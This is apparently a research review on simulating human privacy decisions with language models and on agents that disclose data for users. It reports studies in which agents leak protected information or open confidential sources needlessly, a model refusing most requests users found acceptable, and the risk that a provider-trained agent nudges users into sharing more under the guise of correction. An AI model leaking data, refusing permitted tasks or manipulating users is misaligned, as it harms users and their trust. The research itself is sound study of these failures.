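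The bounded template also labels people's reasons as errors, which is a drawback for this purpose. Participant B's distrust of institutions becomes a "pessimism bias", and searching for their own name gives them an "illusion of control". Participant B might reply that the distrust is justified. The calculus template would let them record it as a judgment about risk, but the bounded template has no obvious place for a well-founded refusal to disclose.

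Some evidence suggests that people's own corrections could be valuable. In a pilot study with 100 people, Joshi and colleagues compared explanations that people wrote for their own answers with explanations written by a model. Accuracy on further opinion questions was 48.5% with the human explanations, 46.7% with the model's best theory-based ones, and 44.6% with its free-form ones. The difference between the human and best theory-based explanations was not statistically significant, but the human ones were much shorter, at about 41 tokens each compared with 124.

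Privacy may be a harder case, because what people write about themselves is closer to an attitude than to a record of behaviour. If Tessa reads that she keeps default settings, she may change the entry to "checks every setting" because she would like to do that. The edited persona would predict her behaviour less well, but might be a better guide for an assistant acting on her behalf. Fawaz and colleagues used published survey data, so they could not test what people would change in their own personas.

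## Telling a model it has limits and building the limits in

The bounded rationality instructions and personas described so far describe limits that the model doesn't have. Suppose the coupon service's privacy policy runs to forty paragraphs, and the thirty-eighth discloses that the company sells phone numbers. A hurried visitor signs up without seeing it. A model told to answer like a hurried visitor has read that paragraph without effort, along with the rest of the prompt, and has to answer as though it had not.

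A designer could instead build the limit in, for example by showing the model only the first paragraph. The model then needs no instruction to overlook the sale, because the text it receives doesn't mention it. Both methods can produce the same sign-up, but they may give different answers on pages that nobody has tested on people, and those pages are the main reason to run a simulation.

### Simulated people who know too much

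*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022) describes a "hyper-accuracy distortion" in simulated people. The paper repeats a type of experiment in which many people estimate the same quantity. In the classic case, from 1907, 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Their guesses varied widely, though the middle one was only 9 pounds off. Aher and colleagues asked participants simulated by six models ten general-knowledge questions, such as how many bones an adult has. With one model, most participants gave exactly the right answer to all ten. Larger and more heavily trained models were more likely to be inhumanly accurate.

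The same distortion could affect disclosure, because people are often wrong about privacy risks. Most of Acquisti and Grossklags' respondents underestimated how easily a birth date, sex and postcode identify someone. A model with more accurate information would have to simulate these people without using it. If it can't, its simulated people may guard their birth dates more carefully than real people do.

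Describing people in more detail doesn't seem to make simulations of them less hyper-rational. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) reports that adding survey and interview answers to demographic facts closed 46% to 64% of the gap between simulated and human data on most measures, but did not measurably reduce hyper-rationality in five economic games. Further training turned the hyper-rationality into excessive generosity rather than reducing it.

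Reasoning before answering can make models' choices still more regular. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparks of Rationality* that reasoning moved models towards the option with the highest expected value. A small Qwen model switched from the safe option to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble became worth more.

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 360 people on three psychological tests. In one test, players bet on whether a coin was under a red or a blue box. People bet little when the boxes were split 6 to 4 and much more when the split was 9 to 1. Two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, bet about 90% of their points whatever the split, and scored higher than people.

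Consistent answers can still be wrong. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports that simulated groups agreed on an answer to a card puzzle more often than human groups did. When the researchers changed the puzzle so that models could not have memorised its answer, the simulated groups still agreed, but mostly on wrong answers.

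Reasoning doesn't remove every human-like influence either. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested twelve models, several released in 2026, on choices between standard and premium products. Cues such as paying with a gift card made all of them choose the premium product more often. Reasoning didn't reduce this effect in any of the four models tested with and without it, and increased it in two. Models may therefore be too rational about gambles, where they can calculate the answer, but much less rational about purchases, which are closer to the coupon decision. Larger models did no better at matching people in SP-ABCBench, but that finding doesn't show which errors they made.

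### Telling a model to be biased

If models are too rational by default, the obvious remedy is to tell them to be less rational. Yee and Sharma tried this with eight biases from behavioural finance in *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models* (ICLR 2026). *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters* (Yee and Koh, 2026) gives a fuller account of what appear to be the same experiments.

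One of the biases was loss aversion, measured as how many times more a loss weighs than an equal gain. Someone with a loss aversion of 2.25, the human benchmark in the study, accepts a fifty-fifty bet that could lose $100 only if it could win at least $225. By default, the models' loss aversion ranged from 1.12 to 1.90. When the prompt described an investor who finds losses particularly painful, their loss aversion rose to 3.0, a third above the benchmark.

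In a disclosure decision with a benefit worth 2, a person with a loss aversion of 2.25 refuses once the expected harm exceeds 0.89. A model simulating a person with a loss aversion of only 1.12 would be too willing to share, accepting until the harm reached 1.79. The instruction raises the loss aversion to 3.0, which makes the simulated person too cautious, refusing once the harm exceeds 0.67.

The other biases show that an instruction doesn't simply add a fixed amount of human error.

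| Measure | "Rational" profile | Biased profile | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | 1.12 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| Following the crowd | 61% | 90% | 70% |
| Correlation of estimates with an arbitrary starting figure | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| How often the truth falls within an "80% certain" range | 47% | 30% | 65% |
| Tendency to sell winning rather than losing investments | 0.06 | 0.21 | 1.60 |

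The models were already more overconfident than people and more influenced by arbitrary figures, so a biased profile moved them further from the benchmark. In the last row, a value of 1 means no bias. By Yee and Koh's definition, 0.06 is a strong bias in the opposite direction, although they call it a near-zero effect. The instruction barely reduced this bias.

Some details weaken the headline result. The abstract reports 24,000 agent-scenario pairs from four models, but Yee and Koh explain that this total includes a fifth model, which they excluded because its answers were often unusable, leaving 19,200 pairs for the main analyses. The "default" is also an instruction. Its rational profile describes an analytical investor who decides by expected value, so a low figure for loss aversion is unsurprising.

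Studies without that profile still find low loss aversion. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports values from 0.88 to 1.585 across its models, and Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, measured 1.09 for GPT-4o. Loss aversion also depends on the task. In a card game where players learned about losses by experience, four of the five models that Li, Zhang and colleagues tested were more loss-averse than people.

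Average human loss aversion is less certain than a figure like 2.25 suggests. Yechiam and Tarabeih cite three meta-analyses with averages of 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. If 1.31 is right, GPT-4o was fairly close to people without any instruction, and raising its loss aversion to 3.0 would make it more than twice as loss-averse as they are.

Even a mild instruction can overshoot. When Tak and colleagues instructed a model to feel mild fear, it never gambled, however good the odds. They also changed the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, in a direction associated with fear. The model then gambled less but still responded to better payoffs, as frightened people do, though these effects were smaller and less reliable. Instructed fear is nearly useless for a privacy simulation, because if a persona refuses every request, researchers can't tell which request is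 worse.

Models can also exaggerate human shortcuts without being asked to use them. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025), six models played rock-paper-scissors under the conditions of an earlier human experiment. People often repeat a winning move and change a losing one. The next move depended on the last result in 63 of 126 model runs and for 36 of 90 people, and the models applied such rules more rigidly than people did. A bounded rationality frame that lists shortcuts could exaggerate them further.

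### A filter on what the model considers

Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyReasoner*, restrict what a model considers when it simulates someone. Their system, released in January 2026, predicts how individual users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, will react to a post about privacy. It uses GPT-4o mini in three steps:

1. The model reads the user's past comments and writes short statements about their privacy experiences, awareness, personality, demographics and culture. Together these form a store of beliefs.
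2. Given a new post, the model selects and ranks the beliefs that the post would bring to the user's mind.
3. The model writes the user's comment from the post and the selected beliefs.

The second step draws on the idea from psychology that people can keep only a few things in working memory at once. A user might have views on advertising, medical records and police surveillance, but a post about a fitness tracker should bring only some of them to mind.

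To score the result, GPT-4o labels the real and the generated comment with any of 14 concerns, such as invasive monitoring or data leakage. Tu and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with those of two people on 100 comments. Cohen's kappa was 0.812, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

The main measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted concerns that were real with the share of real concerns that the system predicted. The score is calculated separately for each concern, then averaged. Accuracy is less useful because most concerns are probably absent from most comments. If a typical comment expressed two of the 14 concerns, a system that never predicted any would be 86% accurate, better than PrivacyReasoner's 83%.

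| Method | What it uses about the user | F1, Hacker News | F1, posts on Apple's plan | F1, interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Nothing | 0.335 | 0.330 | 0.413 |
| Privacy persona | One of five privacy types | 0.403 | 0.339 | 0.409 |
| Retrieval | Summary of past comments similar to the post | 0.449 | 0.435 | 0.435 |
| PrivacyReasoner | Selected beliefs | 0.473 | 0.453 | 0.469 |

The second column of scores comes from 75 reactions to Apple's 2021 plan to scan users' devices for child abuse images, and the third from published interviews about privacy. PrivacyReasoner scored highest each time, and did so again when Tu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with a newer Gemini model. With beliefs taken only from comments about AI, it still scored about 0.41 on posts about online shopping and healthcare.

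Most of the improvement on Hacker News comes from knowing the user's history. PrivacyReasoner's lead over retrieval is 0.024, which is small given standard deviations of 0.015 and 0.010 over three runs. Retrieval also limits what the model considers, since it passes on only the comments most similar to the post.

The experiments don't isolate the effect of the limit either. When Tu and colleagues replaced the filter with a summary of all the beliefs, the score fell to 0.433. But a summary loses detail, so this may show only that detail helps. They didn't compare the filter with the full list of beliefs. If the model did just as well with the full list, leaving beliefs out would have contributed nothing.

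Tu and colleagues also found that scores rose as the system used more past comments, from 25 up to 500, but the gains shrank towards the end. They consider this consistent with bounded rationality. However, almost any prediction method benefits less and less from additional data, so the pattern is weak evidence of human limits.

More fundamentally, the filter reads all the beliefs before picking the most relevant ones, whereas people can overlook relevant facts entirely. Many of Acquisti and Grossklags' respondents, for example, forgot that their bank has data about their card payments. A good filter would have included that fact. PrivacyReasoner therefore models someone with a small but excellent working memory. To simulate ordinary oversights, it would sometimes need to drop the most important fact.

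The generated comments that Tu and colleagues print as examples are also more balanced than the real ones. One user predicted that the scanning in Apple's plan would spread from iPhone photos to all iCloud files and then to files stored on Macs. The generated comment includes the same worry but first calls the intention to protect children "noble". The whole test concerns opinions, which hardly predicted disclosure in Bauer and Schiffinger's data.

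Changing how a model works can have large effects without making it humanlike. In *Diversity Without Fidelity*, Andric (2026) simulated negotiations over new regulations among five parties. When the models kept no notes, 314 of 315 negotiations ended without agreement, including all 135 in which the models reasoned before each move. Andric then gave each party a private notebook with five headings, at most five sentences under each, which the model rewrote every turn. With the notebooks, the two main models reached agreement in 84 of 90 negotiations. Ready-made notes with the same content had no effect, so writing the notes mattered.

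The notebook helps the models as much as it limits them, and its results are no more realistic. Real negotiations of this kind reach full consensus in roughly a third of cases. Simple hand-coded negotiators that followed textbook concession rules also agreed in most runs, so the rules of the game didn't make the models' failure to agree inevitable.

### Does a prompted model only fetch examples?

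Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that no prompt can give a model bounded rationality. The argument, published in May 2026, starts from the way economists often describe human decisions in games:

human choice = classical choice + δ

The classical choice is what a fully rational player would do. The correction δ (delta) is how people's choices differ from it because they can't carry out the whole calculation. Teo proposes that a model's δ is about zero for well-known games. The model was trained on textbooks that contain the solutions, so it retrieves the answer without doing the calculation that people can't complete.

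A prompt can make a model act loss-averse or hasty, but Teo argues that the model does this by recombining the many descriptions of such people in its training text. It is "fetching examples of bounded-rational behaviour, not computing under a bound itself". Reasoning models do compute under a bound, but theirs is set by their computing budget and the length of text they can handle. People are limited by working memory, emotion and time pressure, so they and the models should make different mistakes.

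Yechiam and Tarabeih provide the most direct evidence for retrieval. They gave GPT-4o the abstract of one of the three meta-analyses and then offered it bets. GPT-4o's loss aversion was 1.79 when the abstract put people's at 1.96, and 1.04 when the abstract put it at 1.07. A Qwen model showed a much weaker effect, with values of 1.17 and 1.05. The prompt told both models to answer using only the information provided, so they may have taken the question to be about the people in the paper.

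Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They described to GPT-4o an invented study in which people were loss-averse, and changed only the study's size. The model's loss aversion was 1.26 when the study had 10,583 participants and 1.22 when it had 43, compared with 1.07 after a description of people who seek gains. A careful reader would rely less on a study of 43 people, but the model copied the behaviour almost regardless of how good the evidence was.

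If models copy bias from what they read, they may also copy the behavior described in a bounded rationality frame. The frame describes people as going along with familiar requests, and the model's simulated people then do so, even if there is little evidence that real people would in that situation.

Yee and Koh reject the idea that their models only retrieve stereotypes. Their strongest evidence is that biases were related across tasks as theory predicts. Simulated investors who were more loss-averse in bets also showed more of the related bias when choosing which shares to sell (a correlation of 0.42), and more overconfident ones followed the crowd less (−0.31). But these correlations pool all the profiles, and a description of someone who hates losses can affect both tasks. A model trained on text about the theory could also reproduce the relationships it predicts. For one bias, being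 swayed by a good story about a company, Yee and Koh themselves conclude that the models relied on pattern matching, because the models passed fewer than 15% of the tests designed to detect it.

Teo's stronger claim, that models make the classical choice in familiar games, conflicts with studies Teo cites. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the classical choice is never to cooperate. People cooperated 37% of the time and GPT-3.5 65%, so the model was further from the classical choice than people were. Models also give away more money than people do in games where the classical choice is to give nothing. Retrieval could still explain this, since training text contains plenty of praise for fairness, but then the model has a nonzero δ with a different source.

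The theory is also hard to refute with experiments on frames. If a prompt invites human-like behaviour, Teo counts any human-like answer as retrieval, so such an answer could be evidence against the theory only in an unfamiliar situation.

### When the right output is enough

A designer who wants to know how many visitors will sign up may reasonably not care how the model reaches its prediction. If it predicts 60 sign-ups out of 100 and 60 people sign up, the prediction is useful even though the model was never tired or distracted. Yee and Koh take this view of their own method and ask only whether its results are useful, "regardless of underlying mechanism".

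They also tried to show that the results carry over to a new setting by measuring how strongly a model expects price trends to continue and using this number in a simulated market. Returns in that market had a short-term correlation of 0.18, compared with 0.14 in real data and 0.02 in a market of fully rational traders. However, the model supplied only that number and fixed equations did the trading, so the test doesn't show that a prompted model would trade realistically.

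A model that gives the right outputs in one setting can still have a problem that appears in another. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, a cue that made a purchase feel like a treat led models to choose premium options more often, as it does with people. According to the theory they tested, people do this because they start to care more about quality and less about price. Only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes, and 25% would show both by chance if each change were equally likely to go either way.

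A model of this kind could correctly predict that a friendlier coupon page attracts more sign-ups but be wrong about what happens when the shop halves the discount. Sun and colleagues took their predictions of human behavior from theory and earlier studies instead of giving people the same questions, so the size of the mismatch is uncertain. In one encouraging exception, the cue practically told the model which way to think and the model reasoned first. All four models tested this way showed both changes, so an explicit instruction can sometimes change more than the final choice.

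The reply therefore holds for pages similar to those already tested on people. For other pages, the mechanism matters because it determines which changes the model will respond to. Teo proposes four tests for games: whether δ varies with features of the situation, whether it leans in the direction a known bias predicts, whether past choices affect later ones, and whether it survives rewording. The deciding case would be a new game whose solution is verifiably absent from public training data. Similar tests are possible for the coupon page:

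| Change to the coupon page | A model that retrieves a shortcut | People with limited attention |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence about selling numbers moves from paragraph 2 to 10 to 38 | Notices it everywhere or nowhere | Fewer notice it at each step |
| The scenario is reworded without changing its meaning | Answers may change | Answers stay about the same |
| Over 20 sign-ups, short forms turn out to come from the worst companies | Keeps trusting short forms | Gradually stop trusting them |

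Wording affects people too, as Ghaiumy Anaraky and colleagues found when they gave the same program two labels. Before running the second test, researchers would have to find wordings that people treat as equivalent.

Zheng and colleagues ran something like the third test in rock-paper-scissors. One computer opponent repeated winning moves and changed losing ones, roughly as people do. Models beat it by an average of 4.5 rounds, and people beat it by 2.0. The other opponent changed its move after a win and repeated it after a loss. People beat this one by 6.4 rounds, while the models lost by 6.4. Since people did better against the second opponent than the first, it can't simply have been harder. The models seem to have relied on a familiar pattern after it stopped working, which fits retrieval, although two opponents are too few to be sure.

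A model that has read that few people finish privacy policies could pass the first test by recalling that fact. The intermediate position is therefore the most informative, because general knowledge doesn't include what share of visitors reach paragraph 10. A built-in limit doesn't supply that share either. A designer who cuts the policy off after paragraph 5 for some simulated visitors and after paragraph 20 for others will get a gradual decline, but only a study of real visitors can show where to make the cuts.

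## Agents that disclose on a user's behalf

No published experiment seems to have framed instructions in terms of privacy calculus or bounded rationality for an agent that discloses on a user's behalf. Flemings and Annavaram tested the closest candidates, each frame separately, but their prompts tell a model to answer "as this specific person would", so they are instructions for predicting that person's answers. The arguments for and against using either frame in an agent that holds a real user's data therefore rest on what users want and on experiments with other kinds of guidance.

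### Copying users or correcting them

An agent that is stricter than its user fails at errands the user wanted done. Flemings and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 5,000 requests to share smart-home data without any information about the 500 people involved. Those people had already said which requests they found acceptable. The published scores imply that GPT-5 allowed only about 18% of the acceptable requests. When it also saw 60 earlier decisions by the same person, it allowed about 69%. An agent that predicts its user well blocks fewer useful tasks and lets the user decide how much to value their own information.

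This is a better reason to use past decisions, as Fawaz and colleagues' personas do, than to use the frames. In PrivacySIM, the frames did not make predictions about individuals more accurate.

The main argument against having an agent copy its user's disclosure decisions is that users often regret them. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) cites the observation that even fully informed people often struggle to make privacy choices in their own interests. It also quotes an argument that the sellers who stay in business are those whose contracts and prices suit their customers' psychology. If coupon companies have learned that a familiar logo and a short form win sign-ups, an agent that copies its user's trust in these features will be misled by the same page.

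Agents also have less reason to save effort. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that skipping a privacy notice is rational for a person with little attention to spare. Suppose that reading the coupon service's policy has a 5% chance of revealing a clause that lets the user avoid a harm of 10 units. Reading it is then worth 0.5 units on average. A visitor should skip it if the time and boredom of reading amount to a loss of 2 units. By the same reasoning, an agent should read it if the computing required amounts to a loss of only 0.01 units.

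*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) proposes bounded rationality as a foundation for designing agents because they, like people, work with limited information, computing power and time. An agent comparing forty coupon services, for example, can't investigate every company and needs a rule for when to stop. Designers have reason to work around these limits, but not to give the agent the user's limits as well.

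A more defensible rule is for the agent to keep the user's values but correct the user's errors. In the earlier example, a person disclosed a phone number for a benefit of 2 because they thought the probability of harm was 0.05, when it was actually 0.1. An agent that knows the true probability can value the benefit and the harm as that person does, and refuse. For a user with present bias, the agent would follow the preferences the user expressed in advance.

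Sometimes it is hard to tell a preference from a mistake. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) cites research on chatbot users who misunderstand how companies use their information and resign themselves to disclosing it. If a user gives out a phone number because every shop seems to have it already, the agent could check part of this belief and tell the user if it is wrong, but it has no similar way to check how much the user ought to value privacy.

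Correction also gives power to whoever trains the agent. The same paper warns that a competent agent may serve its provider's commercial goals instead of the user's interests. Such an agent could lead its user to share more under the guise of correction, and the user might not be able to tell this from help.

When the agent can't tell which case it faces, it should consider which error is easier to undo. *PrivWeb* (2025), which describes a system that hides sensitive data from web agents, notes that a leak is permanent, unlike many other errors. If an agent wrongly withholds a phone number, the user loses a coupon but can usually supply the number later.

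### What advice does to an agent with tools

PrivacySkills, which Biéchy and colleagues released in September 2026, comes closest to testing the frames on delegated agents. It varies the guidance while keeping the task the same. In one example, an agent has a flight number and needs the arrival terminal to book a ride. It can get the same answer by asking the user, checking a public flight-tracking page, or opening the user's private travel account, which also contains passport details.

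There are 55 such tasks, covering 11 kinds of personal information. Biéchy and colleagues ran them on five models with downloadable weights, with 3,300 completed runs per model in each condition. Some conditions added the instruction to prefer the least intrusive sufficient source. Others labeled each skill (a written description of something the agent can do), using "minimal" for asking the user, "low" for the public source and "extreme" for the confidential one.

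| Condition | Runs that opened a confidential source |
|---|---|
| No guidance | 30.0% |
| No guidance, urgent request | 30% |
| No guidance, user unavailable | 45% |
| Instruction alone | 28.9% |
| Labels alone | 22.7% |
| Instruction and labels | 14.9% |
| Instruction and labels with the two ends swapped | 33.8% |

Labels alone therefore reduced the use of confidential sources by about 24%, and adding the instruction roughly halved it.

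The confidential source has no advantage in any of these tasks, so an agent that weighed benefit against risk would never open it. A satisficing agent would take the first sufficient source. Because Biéchy and colleagues rotated the order of the three sources, such an agent would open the confidential one in a third of runs. The average was close to this, at 30%, but individual models ranged from 10% to 45%. Agents also used the public source in about 44% of runs and relied on the user alone in only 26%, so they weren't simply taking the first source.

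PrivacySkills would be a good test of the two frames because they predict different results. A researcher could replace the privacy instruction with each frame in turn and see whether the figure falls towards zero or moves towards one third.

The instruction alone lowered the figure by 1.1 percentage points and the labels alone by 7.3, but together they lowered it by 15.1. Only the instruction made privacy a priority, and only the labels identified the risky source. A privacy calculus frame, like the instruction, tells an agent to weigh risks but leaves the agent to find them, so it would probably do little unless the agent were also told which sources are risky.

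How well labels work depends on who writes them. When Biéchy and colleagues swapped the labels for the user and the confidential source, gpt-oss-120b opened confidential sources in 17.7% of runs, compared with 8.3% under the instruction alone. Gemma 4's behavior did not change. A company that supplies its own skill could therefore steer some agents by labeling an intrusive source harmless. Companies could similarly exploit a frame that makes agents trust requests that seem clear and familiar.

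The urgency condition is the closest to a convenience frame. It changed only the request, adding a deadline or a consequence of delay. On average this had no effect, and no model moved by more than 3 points. Mentioning time pressure evidently didn't make these agents hasty, as it might a person. However, the simulated users answered at once, so asking them took no time. An agent might behave differently if its user took an hour to reply, or if it were given a frame in which effort matters.

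Making the user unavailable had a much larger effect. Without this restriction, gpt-oss-120b looked the most cautious, opening confidential sources in only 10% of runs, because it usually asked the user. When it couldn't ask, it opened them in 42% of runs, close to the other models.

An agent can open a private record without disclosing it. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests what newer agents send to others after finding such records. In one case, a recruiter asks an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to send a hiring manager an update about a candidate. The agent finds a sensitive background check and includes it, though the update doesn't need it.

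The twelve agents leaked protected information in 32.5% to 94.4% of first attempts across 936 tasks. These rates don't describe ordinary use, because Guo, Chen and colleagues kept only tasks that had already made another agent leak. Agents leaked credit-card details in 17.1% of cases on average but personal preferences in 84.7%, so they seem to protect data that looks sensitive better than data that is sensitive only in context.

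Guo, Chen and colleagues had a model judge each item from the perspective of each of Westin's three types (fundamentalist, pragmatist and unconcerned), and counted the item as protected only if all three objected to sharing it. The leaks therefore don't depend on which type's privacy preferences are used.

When asked to judge smart-home requests, GPT-5 refused most of those that users would have allowed, whereas agents carrying out tasks shared too much. The models and data differ, so the contrast is only suggestive. Still, if agents err in both directions, a frame that makes them generally more willing or less willing to share will reduce one error and worsen the other.

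An agent can leak private information even when no one has made a request for it to weigh. *AgentTell* (2026) shows that an agent's choice of what to click can reveal private facts about its user. For example, an agent that knows its user has diabetes might open a shop's diabetic range when the general catalogue would have been enough. In tests on simple artificial websites, agents leaked information this way despite explicit privacy instructions, because they didn't consistently recognise a click as a privacy risk.

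### Contextual integrity and a friend's phone number

Under Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity, a disclosure is proper if it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. The theory describes each flow of information by five features: the type of data, the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, and the condition or purpose of sharing. Changing one feature can make a proper disclosure improper.

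Suppose the coupon service offers a user $10 for a friend's mobile number. The friend gave the user this number to arrange a dinner.

| | How the user got the number | What the coupon service wants |
|---|---|---|
| Type of data | Mobile number | Mobile number |
| Person it is about | The friend | The friend |
| Sender | The friend | The user's agent |
| Recipient | The user | A coupon company |
| Condition | To arrange a dinner | To send advertising, in return for $10 |

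Under privacy calculus, the agent should hand over the phone number because the user gains $10 at almost no risk. Contextual integrity rules this out, because people who share a number to arrange a dinner don't expect it to reach advertisers.

A defender of privacy calculus could count the friend's annoyance as a risk to the user. Whether to disclose would then depend on how likely the friend is to find out, which doesn't seem to be what makes the disclosure wrong. Counting the friend's own losses too may be good ethics, but it goes beyond a theory about how people weigh their own benefits and risks.

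Contextual integrity has the opposite weakness when the data belongs to the user, because general norms can be a poor guide to individuals. Giving a restaurant a phone number for a reservation is normal, but some users object, and their agent should respect that. When Flemings and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a list of norms for sharing student data, its F1 score on requests that people found acceptable fell from 60.1 to 38.5.

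People also accept some disclosures that violate norms. In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) wrote nine versions of a message for each of 60 situations in which sharing breaks an established norm, such as telling a mutual friend about the new routine of someone who has survived partner violence. The versions ranged from vague and anonymous to detailed and named. Participants accepted some versions and rejected others in 72% of cases, and rejected all nine in only 13%.

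For the user's own data, an agent might start from the norm and let the user's known wishes override it. But the user's willingness to share the friend's number does not show that the friend would agree.

### Reasoning from the user's own decisions

ARIEL, which Flemings and colleagues presented in December 2025, checks whether a past decision logically implies the answer to a new request. If a user gave a bank a full social security number to open an account, the user should also accept giving that bank part of the number for the same purpose. ARIEL works in these steps:

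1. A language model reads the user's past decisions and ranks the types of data by sensitivity, the recipients by trust, and the senders and purposes in a similar way.
2. For each new request, the system finds past requests that differ from it in at most one feature.
3. If the user allowed the past request and the new one ranks no higher in risk, this counts as a vote to allow. If the user refused the past request and the new one ranks no lower, it counts as a vote to refuse.
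4. The majority decides. If there are no votes or a tie, the system asks the user.

Flemings and colleagues compared this with showing a model the same past decisions and letting it answer "undetermined" when unsure. With GPT-5 and the student data, the F1 score for acceptable requests rose from 74.4 to 84.8. They report this as a 40.6% reduction in error, since the distance from 100 fell from 25.6 to 15.2. The score for a much smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, rose even more on the same data, from 63.4 to 80.4.

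Much of this improvement comes from choosing which requests to answer. With GPT-5, ARIEL decided 1,603 of the 3,020 requests and left the other 47% to the user, while the model with the examples decided 2,961. On the requests ARIEL decided, GPT-5 with the same examples but no option to abstain scored 82.0, and ARIEL's error was about 16% lower. Recognising which requests are hard is still useful, but a user who delegated these decisions to save time might not want almost half of them back.

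ARIEL also copies users' mistakes. If a user once gave a shop their birth date in a hurry, ARIEL treats this as a considered decision and lets that shop have any data it ranks as less sensitive. Users can also be inconsistent. One participant refused to let an assistant share bank details for making transactions but allowed it when no purpose was given. ARIEL refused the second request, and Flemings and colleagues had to count this as an error. It was an error only if an agent should copy such slips rather than correct them.

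People may also want their agents to behave differently from themselves. Guo, Xu and colleagues tested this with 169 participants. Some imagined a person sending messages, and others imagined that person's AI agent sending them automatically. Having an agent send the messages did not significantly change acceptance overall, but it made participants more sensitive to names and other identifying details. When a message was about the person it was sent for, identifying details lowered acceptance if the agent sent it but made little difference if the person did.

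The answers were hypothetical, but they weaken the main argument for copying users. A model that perfectly predicted what people would write themselves could still include a name they would not want their agent to include. ARIEL's data has the same limitation, since neither of its surveys covered agents acting for the respondents.

A shared default would also fit many people badly. On average, two participants who judged the same messages in the same role, with the same kind of sender, agreed on 59% of them, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses.

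The remaining option is for the agent to ask the user, but constant questions may not help users protect themselves. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 450 people used an agent that spoke for them in a group chat. Some agents needed approval for every message, some only when a second model detected sensitive information, and some never.

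People whose agent asked only about risky messages felt more in control than those who approved everything. They also recognised leaks more often (68% compared with 62%), but chance could explain that difference. The figures suggest groups of 50, which would mean 34 people compared with 31. The detector also missed 61 leaks in 2,250 messages, and an agent that relies on such a detector won't ask about leaks the detector misses.

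### When one disclosure leads to another

All of these methods decide on each request separately, but one participant in the interviews for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) worried that harmless-looking fragments, such as a school and a student ID, could together identify a person. Participants also weighed benefits such as personalisation against their concerns, much as privacy calculus describes.

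ARIEL could miss what two pieces of data reveal together, because it only compares how sensitive they are relative to each other. If a user has allowed a shop to have their birth date, and ARIEL ranks a postcode as less sensitive, the shop gets the postcode too.

A further problem is that facts already in an agent's memory lead users to disclose more, as Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin found in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (October 2026). They simulated 300 users, each with 24 facts taken from a real census respondent, such as age, income and health insurance. Each user had 80 conversations with a support agent. Summaries of these conversations accumulated for every user, but only some agents could read the earlier ones. Kaneko and colleagues then measured how many of the facts a model could infer from the summaries.

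By the later conversations, the summaries revealed more about users whose agents had read earlier summaries. These agents gave better answers, but 38% of their responses mentioned a fact about the user from an earlier conversation, often by taking it for granted. Users then confirmed the fact or did not correct it, and the next summary recorded it again.

The timing suggests that the agents' responses caused the extra disclosure. Users were about equally likely to state a fact in their opening messages with and without memory (21.2% and 20.5%). In later messages, after the agent had replied, the shares were 18.5% with memory and 12.1% without.

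To test whether the process reinforces itself, Kaneko and colleagues removed the agent's mentions of some facts over ten conversations. Users newly stated 37 of every 1,000 facts, instead of 58. This reduction was more than twice what the researchers expected from each mention's effect on the user's next message alone, so earlier mentions must also have led to later ones.

Later disclosures can change the result of a privacy calculus. Suppose telling an agent one fact has a benefit of 1 and an expected harm of 0.7, so disclosing seems worthwhile. If half of such disclosures later prompt another with the same harm and no new benefit, the expected harm rises to 0.7 + 0.35 = 1.05, which exceeds the benefit even before counting any disclosures that follow from the second. An agent that weighs each request separately would approve every such request.

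Refusing to answer can also reveal information, although a simple privacy calculus treats it as the safe choice. In runs where the simulated users avoided stating facts about themselves, those without health insurance were more likely to decline to discuss it. After a refusal, the model was more likely to guess "not insured" next, which made it right more often about uninsured users and wrong more often about insured ones. An incorrect guess often stayed in memory if users left it alone, and correcting it revealed the truth.

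Most of this evidence comes from simulated users, who may behave differently from real people. In a pilot with eight real people, the model inferred new facts about each person more often when the agent used its memory. Kaneko and colleagues measured what the agent's own record reveals, not what the agent passes on to companies, but an agent that later fills in forms for the user can disclose whatever the record contains.

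The most effective remedy was a short instruction telling the agent not to state, assume or ask the user to confirm personal facts unless the user raised them. In tests on two models, it reduced what the record revealed to about the level without memory and kept most of the improvement in answers that memory provided. Anonymising the users' messages or the stored summaries lost much more of that improvement.

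The general privacy instruction in PrivacySkills had almost no effect by itself. Kaneko and colleagues' instruction had more effect, probably because it names an act that the agent can recognise in its own draft without judging how risky anything is.
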